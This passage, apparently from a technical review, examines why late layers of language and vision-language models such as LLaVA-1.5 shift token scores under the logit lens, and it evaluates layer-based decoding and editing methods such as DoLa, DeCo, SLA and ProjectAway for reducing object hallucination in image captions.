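The simplest explanation is that, as the late layers narrow the prediction to the next token, they lower the scores of words that would be ungrammatical or otherwise wrong there. A description consists largely of function words, punctuation marks and the later pieces of longer words, and even where a noun comes next, only a few nouns fit. If this explanation is right, the score of "sofa" should fall after "A dog is lying on", where the next word is "a", but not after "A dog is lying on a red".

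Another possibility is that late components adjust every token's score by how common the token is in text:

new logit_w = logit_w + α log f_w

Here f_w is the token's share of the training text and α is the strength of the adjustment. If "a" is 1,000 times as common as "sofa", an α of 0.1 raises the logit of "a" by 0.69 relative to "sofa", which doubles its odds. A negative α would favour rare words. If this explanation is right, the size of the shift should depend on a word's frequency and not on its meaning. "Sofa" and an equally common word for something absent from the picture should shift by the same amount, and a rare function word such as "whereas" should gain much less than "a".

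A strong enough push towards common words moves each token towards its frequency rank, so it can raise some object words while lowering others. If "chair" were the 3,000th most common token, the push would lower it from rank 500 but raise it from rank 5,000, which is roughly where Li and colleagues found the visible objects that the model never mentioned. Frequency can therefore explain a rise of "a" more easily than a fall of object words that already rank poorly.

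The language-prior explanation is the most relevant to hallucination. It holds that the model's expectations about which words usually go together override what it extracted from the picture. If the picture shows a pineapple on a desk, "pineapple" might lead in an earlier layer and then lose to "laptop". Words that the picture supports should therefore fall below words that the text makes likely, even at positions where the supported word is the correct next word. Decoding methods such as DeCo, which adds an earlier layer's scores to the final ones, rely on this explanation.

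Finally, the peak may come from the lens itself. The output matrix is trained to read the final layer's states, and the penultimate layer's states may lack something that the last layer always adds. In that case, the lens ranks object words too high at the penultimate layer, and the model does not suppress them afterwards. A trained decoder such as the tuned lens should then move or remove the peak, although a decoder trained to match the final output could also hide real suppression.

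### Word frequency in the output head

*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of the component studies, examines the model's final operations. In GPT-2, the final normalisation ends by adding a learned bias vector b. For every input, this adds the same amount, w · b, to the logit of the token with vector w.

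Kobayashi and colleagues ran 5,000 web texts through GPT-2 and BERT, with and without this bias, and averaged the predictions over all positions. They calculated the KL divergence between the average prediction and the word frequencies in the training text. Removing the bias raised the divergence from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2 and from about 0.2 to 0.39 in BERT, so the bias pushes both models towards common words. The effect was much weaker in larger versions of GPT-2, where the divergence rose only to 0.34 in the medium model and 0.17 in the two largest.

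The constants w · b followed word frequency closely in the smallest GPT-2, with a rank correlation of 0.78. After Kobayashi and colleagues further trained the model on abstracts of machine-learning papers, their correlation with word frequencies in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. Training a vision-language model on image descriptions could likewise change any frequency bias it inherits from its language model.

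This bias cannot explain a peak before the final layer. The logit lens applies the final normalisation, including its bias, at every layer, so w · b raises the logit of "a" by the same amount in every reading. LLaVA-1.5 is also built on a Llama model, and Llama models have no bias in their normalisation, so any push towards frequent words in LLaVA-1.5 would have to come from some other component.

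### Outlier dimensions

One possible cause is a small set of entries in the last hidden state that have extreme values for most inputs. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for these entries in eight text-only models. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and had it predict the first token of the next word. They counted an entry as an outlier dimension if its median size was among the top 1 percent of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand entries.

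The researchers then set either the outlier dimensions or all the other dimensions to zero. The table gives results for four of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without outliers | Distinct tokens predicted, full model | Distinct tokens without outliers | Distinct tokens with only outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
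| Qwen2.5 14B | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| Gemma 9B | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |

With only the outlier dimensions left, Llama 3 mostly predicted "in", a comma, an opening bracket or "and". Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Five of the eight models used their outlier dimensions to favour common tokens. Gemma and OPT hardly used theirs. In StableLM, removing them made the predictions less varied.

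The outlier dimensions raise the logits of common words even when those words would be wrong. In contexts where Pythia-12B predicts "States", they still add about 5 to the logit of "the", roughly as much as when "the" is the right answer. The model predicts "States" because the other dimensions raise its logit enough to overcome this effect. Macocco and colleagues therefore compare the outlier dimensions to a constant term that the rest of the hidden state has to outweigh.

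Most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, so they could make function words rise at the end. Part of this jump may come from how the researchers compared the layers. They multiply the last-layer values directly by the unembedding matrix, so those values apparently already include the final normalisation, which the lens would also apply to earlier layers. In Llama 3, however, the boost seems to come only from the last feed-forward layer, which would make it a real difference between the penultimate and final readings.

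### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Other components of the last layer can push in the opposite direction. In the feed-forward sum described earlier, each weight is the activation of one neuron and multiplies that neuron's output vector. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes token-frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of that token's frequency.

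To find neurons that act through word frequency, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron's activation at its average and recorded how much the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated the calculation but restored the part of the logits that follows word frequency. If the change in error shrank substantially, the neuron had been affecting the error largely through that part. They found such neurons in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and the smallest GPT-2.

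One of these neurons, in the last layer of Pythia-410M, moves the model's predictions closer to the word frequencies in its training text. Its output vector does this by lowering common tokens and raising rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model, on average, already gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies. If "the" makes up 5 percent of the training text and the model gives it a probability of 20 percent at some step, moving closer to the training frequency means lowering that probability. So we can't conclude from the existence of frequency neurons that the final layer favours function words without knowing the combined effect of all these neurons.

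The same study examined entropy neurons, which have large output vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. Like the large third entry in the earlier example, they lengthen the hidden state, which makes the model less confident but hardly changes the ranks. In the smallest GPT-2, limiting the activation of one such neuron while the model processed repeated text reduced the entropy of its predictions by up to 70 percent. (Entropy is low when a few tokens have most of the probability.)

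This mechanism accounts for around 80 percent of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, but only about 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma. If LLaVA-1.5 inherited it from Llama 2, a correct word could lose probability in the last layer without dropping in rank. That might contribute to examples such as "motorcycle", whose rival "truck" also lost probability late. It cannot explain much of Li and colleagues' peak, because that peak is in rank.

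### Late-layer sharpening

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) looked for broader changes with depth in 11 GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. Like Geva and colleagues, they scored each neuron's output vector against the vocabulary. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a small group of tokens, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a small group. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the model, are most common at about 85 percent of its depth and then decline. Suppression neurons are most common in the last few layers, where they outnumber prediction neurons.

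Feed-forward outputs are also largest towards the end. The paper calls this last stage residual sharpening and proposes that the model removes features that are no longer useful and narrows its choice of the next token. This resembles early excitation, since the model first raises many candidates and then removes most of them. In a 32-layer model, though, prediction neurons would be most common around layer 27, several layers before the penultimate one.

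Sharpening supports the grammar explanation if the late layers mainly remove words that don't fit. Some evidence suggests that late neurons respond to grammatical form. Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of prediction and suppression neurons to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". Classifiers that used groups of neurons sometimes did better than the model's own top prediction.

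However, the study counts neurons without sorting the tokens they affect into function words and content words. A suppression neuron that makes "sofa" less likely prevents an error after "lying on" but may cause one after "lying on a red". The paper notes that its averages over many tokens may hide effects on particular classes of token.

In some Pythia models, entropy rose in the final layers, making the distribution flatter, so late layers do not always sharpen the prediction. Swapping the last two layers ruined Pythia's predictions but largely preserved GPT-2's. The role of the last layer therefore seems to differ between model families, and a result from one family may not apply to LLaVA-1.5.

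### A content word that falls where it fits

The strongest evidence against a purely grammatical explanation comes from prompts about capital cities. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) used 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is" with the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. The country's name became noticeable in the readings at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Both then lost much of their probability at the end, although the capital would have been a correct next word.

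Lv and colleagues traced this loss to both parts of the final layer. Most of its attention heads focus on the first position in the text and copy common tokens from it, such as "and", "a" and the full stop. The feed-forward part moves the hidden state away from the correct answer and towards a frequency-weighted average of all token vectors. When the researchers blocked attention to the first position and subtracted the feed-forward contribution, the average probability of the correct capital rose from 5.53 to 25.93 percent. They report similar suppression in larger models, including Llama 2 7B.

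This is a frequency effect at a step where a content word is expected, and the intervention shows that the final layer causes it. But the sentence could also continue with "not" or "the" instead of the capital, and GPT-2 tends to favor such safe continuations. When the prompt began with worked examples showing that the answer should be a city, the final decline was relatively small. Part of the decline may therefore reflect uncertainty about how the sentence continues rather than a loss of the fact.

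Lv and colleagues point out that an earlier study missed the final decline because it tracked the answer's rank, which stayed first, instead of its probability, which fell. They suggest that the final layer protects the model from the large training loss for being confidently wrong. Removing this protection looks beneficial on these prompts because the model's leading candidate was usually right, but it could do harm where that candidate is wrong.

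### Late changes in vision-language models

Other words of the same kind can also outrank the correct answer. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B which numbered dot a line would hit. The study supplied the beginning of the answer, such as "The line would hit dot number", and used the logit lens to read the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 at each of the 64 layers. It ran ten trials for each beginning.

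The probability of the correct digit, 1, rose steeply in layers 35–45, where it briefly became the top digit at 0.40 to 0.50. Later layers replaced it, and the final distribution centred on 5, which matches what people report. This happened when the answer began as a judgement about the line, but not when it began "The topmost dot is the", where the correct answer is also 1.

Grammar cannot explain this change, because 1 and 5 fit the sentence equally well. Frequency is also an unlikely cause, because 1 is probably more common than 5 in ordinary text. The result looks like a late override of a correct answer, as expected under the language-prior explanation. But the 1 in the middle layers may not reflect correct processing of the line. It also rose after "The topmost dot is the", so it could be a default first guess for a sentence about numbered dots. A picture in which the correct dot had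 a different number would separate these two possibilities. It is also unclear whether the later 5 comes from the model's knowledge of language or from an error in processing the image.

Text-only models show a similar late loss when they count characters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) takes readings before attention and before the feed-forward part of each layer to find where the correct answer loses its lead. The same method could show whether attention or the feed-forward part replaces the 1 in Qwen2.5-VL.

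*When Language Overwrites Vision* gives the clearest example of function words displacing visual content. When the researchers removed the direction shared by text inputs, object words appeared at the image positions. The model doesn't have to predict a next word at an image patch, so grammar is unlikely to explain the function words there. The shared direction resembles the constant push towards common words that Macocco and colleagues found in text-only models. However, the result could also mean that the lens decodes these states incorrectly, and the paper's examples don't show that the effect is the same at generation positions.

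### Which explanations fit together

The grammar, frequency and lens explanations could all be true, and the last two overlap. If the last layer gave common words a constant boost, it would be adjusting for frequency, and it would also make the logit lens inaccurate at the penultimate layer. So if a trained decoder removed the peak, that would support the lens explanation without ruling out the frequency explanation.

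The language-prior explanation can be true alongside the others, but it requires stronger evidence than a drop in a content word's score at the step where that word should come next. Lv and colleagues found the same drop in text-only models. A better test would compare two equally common nouns at the same step, one for a visible object and one that the text makes likely. A pure frequency adjustment adds the same amount to both logits, so it cannot reverse their order. If "pineapple" named the visible object and ranked above the noun for an absent object in the penultimate layer but below it in the final one, frequency and grammar would both be poor explanations. The lens could still have decoded the penultimate state inaccurately, so the result would also need to hold under another decoder or in an intervention.

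The component studies that support the frequency explanation all used text-only models, although these include Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, which are close relatives of the language models inside LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Gupta and colleagues' finding that function words usually settle early under the tuned lens supports the lens explanation, but it also comes from text-only models. The language-prior explanation has the most direct support from vision-language models, from individual cases such as the motorcycle and the numbered dots. In both cases, however, another content word or digit ranks above the correct word, so they do not explain a rise of "a" or "this".

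Grammar seems the most likely main cause of the average peak. A model writes a sentence one word at a time, and the averages include many steps where the tracked word would be an error. A frequency adjustment may strengthen the rise of the most common function words, though its effect on object words depends on where they already rank. The language prior may matter more for hallucination than for this peak, because replacing a correct object with a likely one can change a description without involving function words.

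## Experiments that use or change what the lens reads

If late layers sometimes replace a correct word with a likely one, adding back the scores from earlier layers should improve the answer. DeCo does this, and so does self-logits augmentation (SLA), which Li and colleagues built on early excitation. DoLa, an older method, subtracts the earlier scores instead. All three methods change only the final scores. Other experiments edit the hidden states or retrain the model.

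### DoLa subtracts an earlier reading

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, wanted to reduce factual errors in text-only models. In their main example, the correct answer is "Olympia", the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while "Olympia" gains probability in the higher layers. DoLa therefore rewards tokens for gaining probability:

score(x) = log q_N(x) − log q_M(x)

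Here q_N is the final distribution and q_M is the reading at an earlier layer M. At each step, the method picks the candidate layer whose reading differs most from q_N. For the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, the candidates are the even-numbered layers in one half of the model, and the method uses a validation set to choose which half.

Suppose the final layer gives "Seattle" 0.5 and "Olympia" 0.4, while layer M gives them 0.5 and 0.05. "Seattle" scores log 1 = 0 and "Olympia" scores log 8 = 2.08. A nonsense token that rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 would score log 100 = 4.6, more than either. To prevent this, DoLa excludes every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the most probable token's.

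Chuang and colleagues also looked at which words change late, by asking LLaMA-7B who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize and in which year. In the higher layers, the readings for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" still differed greatly from the final output. The readings for "was", "the", "to" and "in", and for phrases copied from the question, barely changed after the middle layers. This logit lens result agrees with Gupta and colleagues' finding, made with the tuned lens, that function words settle early. The evidence is mostly this one example, though the paper adds a preliminary quantitative check.

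On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 26.9 to 40.8 percent for LLaMA-7B and from 34.8 to 49.2 percent for LLaMA-65B. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 10.8 to 10.5 percent for the smaller model and rose from 51.2 to 54.0 percent for the larger one.

### DeCo adds an earlier reading

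*MLLM can see?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a picture for which LLaVA-1.5 gives the correct words "umbrella" and "blue" high probabilities from layer 18. The hallucinated words "bird" and "green" become likely only around layer 30, where the probabilities of the correct words drop sharply and end up lower than those of the hallucinated ones.

They then looked for the same pattern in descriptions of 500 COCO photographs. For every hallucinated object, they fed the preceding text back to LLaVA-1.5-7B and read the next-word probabilities at each of its 32 layers. They kept the cases where a correct word was still among the final layer's top tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability. The layers where a correct word was more probable than the hallucinated one by a set margin were mostly layers 20–28.

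This is better evidence of a late loss than Li and colleagues' average ranks, because the model named an object at each of these steps. But the analysis includes only steps where the hallucinated word won in the end, so if two candidates simply trade places from layer to layer, it can only show the correct word losing. It would help to run the same analysis on steps where the model named a real object. If a wrong candidate often led in layers 20–28 of those steps and then lost, the late layers would be correcting errors as well as causing them.

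To find the cause, Wang and colleagues removed the picture and kept the text. The hallucinated word was still among the candidates 91.05 percent of the time, which they take as a sign that the model's prior knowledge suppresses the correct word. This is hard to judge without the same figure for correct words, since a set covering 90 percent of the probability can include many plausible nouns. The model also wrote the preceding text when it had the picture, so that text may still carry information about the picture.

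A separate test used trained classifiers instead of the lens. LLaVA-type models were given the sentence "The image contains" followed by an object's name, and a classifier at each layer judged from the last hidden state whether the object was there. Accuracy was around 80 percent even for absent objects that the models tended to hallucinate, and it was higher before the final layers. The models' states therefore contain information about whether a named object is present, but the models may extract it only after they receive the name, which is too late to stop them from writing that name.

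DeCo corrects the final logits as follows:

new logits = z_N + α m z_A

z_N are the final logits and z_A are the logits from a chosen earlier layer A. The method searches layers 20–28 for the highest probability that any of the final layer's candidates reaches, and takes the layer where this happens. The factor m is the highest probability in that layer's reading, so an uncertain layer has less influence, and α is a constant. Suppose "laptop" has a final logit of 5 and "pineapple" 4.5, but at layer A they have 2 and 4. If α m is 0.5, the new logits are 6 and 6.5, and "pineapple" wins.

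Wang and colleagues tested the selection rule and found that the most probable candidate in layers 20–28 was the correct word 61.69 percent of the time. Searching layers 15–28 raised this to 71.14 percent, but they kept the narrower range to save computation. The earlier layers are therefore often wrong too.

The table gives the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIR-S) under greedy decoding.

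| Model | Unmodified | DoLa | DeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 58.8 | 48.4 | 41.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 27.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 | 47.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen-VL | 46.0 | 46.8 | 42.2 |

DeCo lowered the score for all four models, while DoLa raised it slightly for three. In Li and colleagues' own comparison, DoLa lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 46.4 to 45.4 but raised Shikra's from 56.8 to 60.0.

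### How subtracting and adding can both help

Let z_E be the logits at some earlier layer and d = z_N − z_E the change since then. A log probability is a logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, so DoLa ranks the plausible tokens by d alone. DeCo, with c standing for α m, ranks tokens by

z_N + c z_E = (1 + c) z_N − c d

Given the same earlier layer at the same step, DoLa would therefore make a word more likely if its score rises after that layer, while DeCo would make it less likely.

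DoLa and DeCo can both help because a word whose probability rises in the late layers is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. "Olympia" rises late, apparently because the model retrieves the fact late, but "bird" also rises late even though there is no bird. DoLa uses the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one, while DeCo uses a layer that gives high probability to a word that is still likely at the final layer. Either method's success on its own task is therefore only weak evidence about whether late layers generally improve or damage a prediction.

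This account doesn't explain the results on POPE, where the answer is only "yes" or "no", so neither method can have worked by restoring an object word. With greedy decoding, both methods improved the POPE scores of all four models that Wang and colleagues tested. MiniGPT-4's F1 score rose from 58.5 to 72.8 with DoLa and to 77.4 with DeCo. A model that answers "yes" too often could benefit from almost any change that makes "no" more likely. Results broken down by answer would show whether that happened here.

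### The window test of SLA

SLA averages the logits from the w layers before the final one and mixes the average into the final logits:

new logits = (1 − γ) z_N + γ z_avg

The weight γ is between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues normally use γ = 0.3 and w = 5. The formula equals z_N − γ (z_N − z_avg), so SLA penalises logits that rise late, as DeCo does. Unlike DeCo, SLA uses the same layers at every step.

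They varied both settings and measured CHAIR-S. Layer 31 is the penultimate layer here.

| Weight γ | Layer 31 only | 30–31 | 29–31 | 28–31 | 27–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| 0.2 | 56.6 | 49.4 | 47.4 | 46.8 | 43.2 |
| 0.3 | 62.0 | 55.4 | 49.2 | 45.8 | 42.8 |
| 0.4 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 46.6 |

The paper's table doesn't include the model's name or its score without SLA. The model is probably LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, which scores 46.4 unmodified in the paper's main results. SLA changes little when γ is 0.1, and all five scores in that row are within about two points of 46.4. The unmodified scores for Shikra (56.8), MiniGPT-4 (35.2) and InstructBLIP (38.0) are much further from the scores in that row.

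On that assumption, the best setting lowers CHAIR-S by 3.6 points, or about 8 percent. If the test used 500 photographs, as the main results did, that is 18 fewer captions with a hallucinated object. Mixing in the penultimate layer alone makes captions worse at every weight tested, and a weight of 0.3 raises CHAIR-S by 15.6 points, or 78 captions.

This fits poorly with the idea behind SLA, because Li and colleagues found that content words rank best on average in the penultimate layer. They suggest that the logits keep changing in the late layers and that a larger window smooths them. The table also fits a simpler explanation. A window of w layers gives each layer a weight of γ/w, so a larger window gives the penultimate layer less influence. The four settings that give it a weight of exactly 0.1 use one, two, three and four layers, and score 48.2, 49.4, 49.2 and 48.8 respectively. All settings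 with a higher weight score above 52, and all those with a lower weight score below 49.

The larger window therefore seems to help mainly by reducing the weight of the penultimate layer. But this alone could only bring the score back to 46.4, so the earlier layers in the window probably also contribute to the best result. These earlier layers overlap with the range that DeCo uses.

The harm may occur because the penultimate layer favours content words in general, including hallucinated ones. Mixing in that layer may add objects that fit the scene whether or not they are there. The F1 score, which also counts missed objects, fell from 76.2 to 72.9 as the weight rose from 0.1 to 0.3, so any real objects gained did not make up for the extra hallucinations.

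### The steering vector behind the 40 percent figure

The paper's headline result, a reduction in hallucination of about 40 percent, belongs to VISTA, which combines SLA with a steering vector. To build the vector, Li and colleagues run the prompt with and without the picture and subtract the last position's hidden states at each layer:

v_l = h_l(with picture) − h_l(without picture)

As the model generates text, the method adds a multiple of v_l to the hidden state at every layer, then rescales the state to its original length. This requires no lens readings, and it amplifies whatever the picture changed, including information the lens can't read.

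With greedy decoding, VISTA lowered CHAIR-S from 46.4 to 20.4 for LLaVA-1.5, from 35.2 to 19.8 for MiniGPT-4, from 56.8 to 31.4 for Shikra and from 38.0 to 27.4 for InstructBLIP. If the window test used LLaVA-1.5, SLA alone accounts for 3.6 points of that model's 26-point drop. The other 22.4 points may not all come from the vector, since the two parts may strengthen each other, but most of the drop clearly depends on the vector. In the same comparison, PAI, an earlier method that strengthens attention to the picture and doesn't use SLA, lowered LLaVA-1.5's score to 22.8.

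VISTA's POPE results give a better idea of what SLA adds, because Li and colleagues reduced the vector's strength from 0.17 to 0.01 for LLaVA-1.5 on that benchmark. With greedy decoding, that model's accuracy rose from 84.79 to 86.15 percent, and the other three models gained between 0.3 and 1.1 points.

### What a better caption score proves

When DeCo or SLA lowers CHAIR, the readings from earlier layers evidently contain information that helps choose the next word, at least for that model and those pictures. Meaningless readings would be unlikely to help four models. But the improvement doesn't show that the model recognised an object and later suppressed it, because the correction changes the logits of every token at every step, and a caption can improve for several reasons.

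A model can lower CHAIR-S by mentioning less, for example by stopping early or leaving out minor objects. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, VISTA removes a nonexistent building from the description of a stop sign, but the new description is also shorter. F1 and recall guard against this to some extent, but they only cover the object categories that COCO labels.

Small gains are also hard to compare between papers because the baseline scores differ. Unmodified LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding scores 45.0 in Wang and colleagues' test and 46.4 in Li and colleagues'. Li and colleagues also tuned SLA's settings on 100 other COCO pictures, so those settings may not suit a different kind of image.

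A stricter test would add the earlier layers' reading from a different photograph while keeping the text the same. If CHAIR fell just as much, the gain would not depend on the earlier layers' information about the picture. It would also help to record which words DeCo changes. Mostly replacing "bird" with "umbrella" would support the idea that later layers lose visual information, but if DeCo mostly ended sentences sooner, the lens would have improved the score without revealing a suppressed object.

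### Editing the image positions

In *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) used the lens to detect hallucinations and then edited the hidden states to remove them. They measured the model's internal confidence in an object as the highest probability that the object's word reaches at any image position and any layer. Using captions of 5,000 COCO photographs, they compared this score with the probability the model gave the word when writing it. Attention to the picture outperformed the same score in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, which is by a different Jiang and colleagues.

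| Model | AUROC, output probability | AUROC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cambrian-1 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Chance is 0.5. The last two rows come from a smaller test with 500 photographs. The readings at image positions help distinguish real objects from hallucinated ones in all four models. The score works better for some objects than for others. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues suspect that "person" often scores poorly because the lens gives higher probabilities to more specific words, such as "skier" or "doctor", at the image patches.

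Their editing method, ProjectAway, runs an object's name through the language model as text and takes a hidden state t from it. It then changes the hidden state k at every image position where k · t is positive:

k′ = k − α (k · t / ‖t‖²) t

With α = 1, this removes the part of k that lies along t. If k is (1.5, 0.5) and t is (2, 0), the result is (0, 0.5). With α = 3.5, the value used for LLaVA-1.5, the result is (−3.75, 0.5). The component along the object's direction is then reversed and 2.5 times as large as before. The value used for InstructBLIP was 1.5, which reverses the component less strongly.

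They first used COCO's labels to identify the hallucinated objects. When they edited these objects one at a time, 86.0 percent disappeared from LLaVA-1.5's captions, compared with 6.9 percent of correctly named objects. They conclude that hallucinated objects have weaker support at the image positions, which fits the model's lower internal confidence in them.

When they edited all of a picture's hallucinated objects together, 72.8 percent disappeared, but the total number of hallucinated objects fell only from 4,372 to 3,348, so many of the remaining ones must be new. The number of correct objects hardly changed, from 15,053 to 15,061. As a partial control, they edited the correct objects instead, and the number of hallucinated objects rose to 4,583. So disturbing the image positions does not by itself reduce hallucination.

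In a more practical test on 500 photographs, they edited every mentioned object whose internal confidence was below a threshold, without using the labels. CHAIR-S fell from 52.4 with beam search to 42.0 with the edits for LLaVA-1.5, and from 53.4 to 43.8 for InstructBLIP. (The headings for the two CHAIR measures seem to be swapped in the paper's table.) For the newer models, it fell from 23.8 to 17.2 for LLaVA-NeXT and from 9.2 to 6.6 for Cambrian-1, with no loss of recall in either.

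These edits are stronger evidence that the model uses the information than a decoding correction is, because the later layers have to process the changed states before the answer changes. They are also more selective than replacing whole patch vectors, as Neo and colleagues did. But t is a full hidden state, not the output matrix's vector for the object's word, so it may also contain what text inputs have in common, which the edit would remove or reverse too.

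The best layer to edit is also not always one where the lens works well. In LLaVA-1.5, the researchers edited layer 19, around where object words begin to appear at patches, but in InstructBLIP the best choice was layer 1, where the lens usually performs poorly. A more direct test would remove only the direction that the output matrix uses to score "dog", and compare the resulting captions with those produced when an equally large part of the state that doesn't affect the reading is removed instead.

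### Strengthening the middle layers without the lens

Other researchers have made use of the middle layers without decoding them into words. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, added noise to 500 COCO photographs and asked whether certain objects were present. They then restored one component's original output at a time and calculated its recovery rate:

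RR = (P_patched − P_noisy) / (P_clean − P_noisy)

Each P is the probability of "yes". If this probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 with the noise and returns to 0.6 after the repair, the recovery rate is 0.5. Attention outputs in the middle layers had a particularly strong effect at the last position of the prompt.

Their method, Intermediate Representation Injection, takes the three layers with the highest recovery rates and adds their outputs to those of later layers:

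new a_l = a_l + λ Σ RR_k a_k

The sum covers the chosen layers k that come before l, and the method then rescales the vector to its original length. It treats the feed-forward outputs the same way. CHAIR-S for LLaVA-1.5 fell from 52.8 to 34.6. Shorter captions cannot explain this drop, because average caption length rose from 93.4 to 95.8. Recall also rose, from 77.3 to 78.2 percent. For Qwen2-VL-7B, a 2024 model, CHAIR-S fell from 24.8 to 14.2.

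On the hardest POPE questions, accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 rose from 78.96 to 85.17 percent. When Li, Ye and colleagues restricted both the source and target layers to the last ten, accuracy reached only 80.42 percent, and with the first ten it fell to 78.46 percent. These results support DeCo's assumption that the middle layers hold useful information that the final answer doesn't fully reflect. They aren't evidence for the words that the lens finds in those layers, because the method never decodes the layers into words. The injected vectors could help by carrying information that doesn't clearly correspond to any word in the vocabulary.

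### Training the patches to give the right words

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* adds a loss during fine-tuning that penalizes patches that decode to the wrong word. One test compares the patches where a word scores highly with the outline of the object that a phrase describes. On the RefCOCO dataset, the overlap rose from 61.2 percent with ordinary fine-tuning to 67.8 percent with the extra loss for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from 65.1 to 71.2 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Because the loss trains exactly these readings on the same kind of data, the higher overlap alone is not evidence of better vision.

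Answers in words are a fairer test. The researchers asked the models to write the coordinates of an object's centre in 1,500 pictures, using categories that were not in the training data:

| Measure | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pointing error, pixels | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.95 | 9.21 |
| Median pointing error, pixels | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.95 | 6.30 |
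| General questions (VQAv2), accuracy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.9% | 79.0% |
| General questions (VQAv2), accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.6% | 80.9% |
| Reasoning questions (GQA), accuracy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.9% | 62.1% |
| Reasoning questions (GQA), accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.5% | 60.7% |

The training greatly improved the lens readings and also made the models better at locating objects. The POPE gains suggest that the models became somewhat better at judging whether an object is present. But their performance on general questions barely changed.

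The POPE gains may not come from readability, because the extra loss uses boxes that show where each object is, while the comparison model trained on the yes-or-no questions without boxes. In another experiment, two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B both trained on boxes and then answered POPE questions without further training. Accuracy was 86.3 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learned from the boxes only by writing their coordinates, and 87.9 percent with the extra loss. The original model scored 86.8 percent. The 1.6-point advantage of the extra loss over ordinary fine-tuning is smaller than the 3.4 points in the main test.

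Applying the loss to layers 13–16 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a POPE accuracy 2.5 points lower than applying it to the last layer alone. But the last layer's output at an image position has no effect on the answer, so the better reading there cannot have improved the answers. The gain must come from the loss changing weights that also affect the earlier states and the text positions.

A model could satisfy the loss by writing "cat" at the right patches in its last layer without using that word for anything. The sharper maps would be more faithful explanations, as the paper presents them, only if the answer depends on the highlighted patches. Researchers could check this by replacing those patches in the input and measuring how often the answer changes, both before and after training. To test whether the vocabulary matters, they could train on the same boxes using a separate classifier at each patch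 instead of the output matrix. If the answers improved just as much, the benefit would come from learning where objects are, not from making the patches readable as words.

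## Tests against known answers

Researchers can check a reading only when they know the answer by other means, such as when people have labelled the objects in a photograph or when the researchers have trained the model to hide a particular word. If a change based on the readings improves captions, that does not show that the readings were correct.

### Detecting hallucinated objects

The simplest lens detector uses the internal confidence score of Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, which is an object word's highest probability across all image positions and layers. It classifies objects that score below a threshold as hallucinated.

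Che, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinatory Image Tokens*, tested the same score on 200 COCO photographs that consistently make models hallucinate. People had marked which objects in the captions were actually in the photographs. The researchers compared the score with the model's uncertainty when writing the word and with a new method called EAZY. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

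| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Hallucinated objects caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output uncertainty | 50.6% | 0.51 | 26% |
| Internal confidence (logit lens) | 62.6% | 0.72 | 40% |
| EAZY | 78.8% | 0.78 | 73% |

The lens was clearly better than output uncertainty, but at the threshold used it accepted about 60 percent of the hallucinated objects as real.

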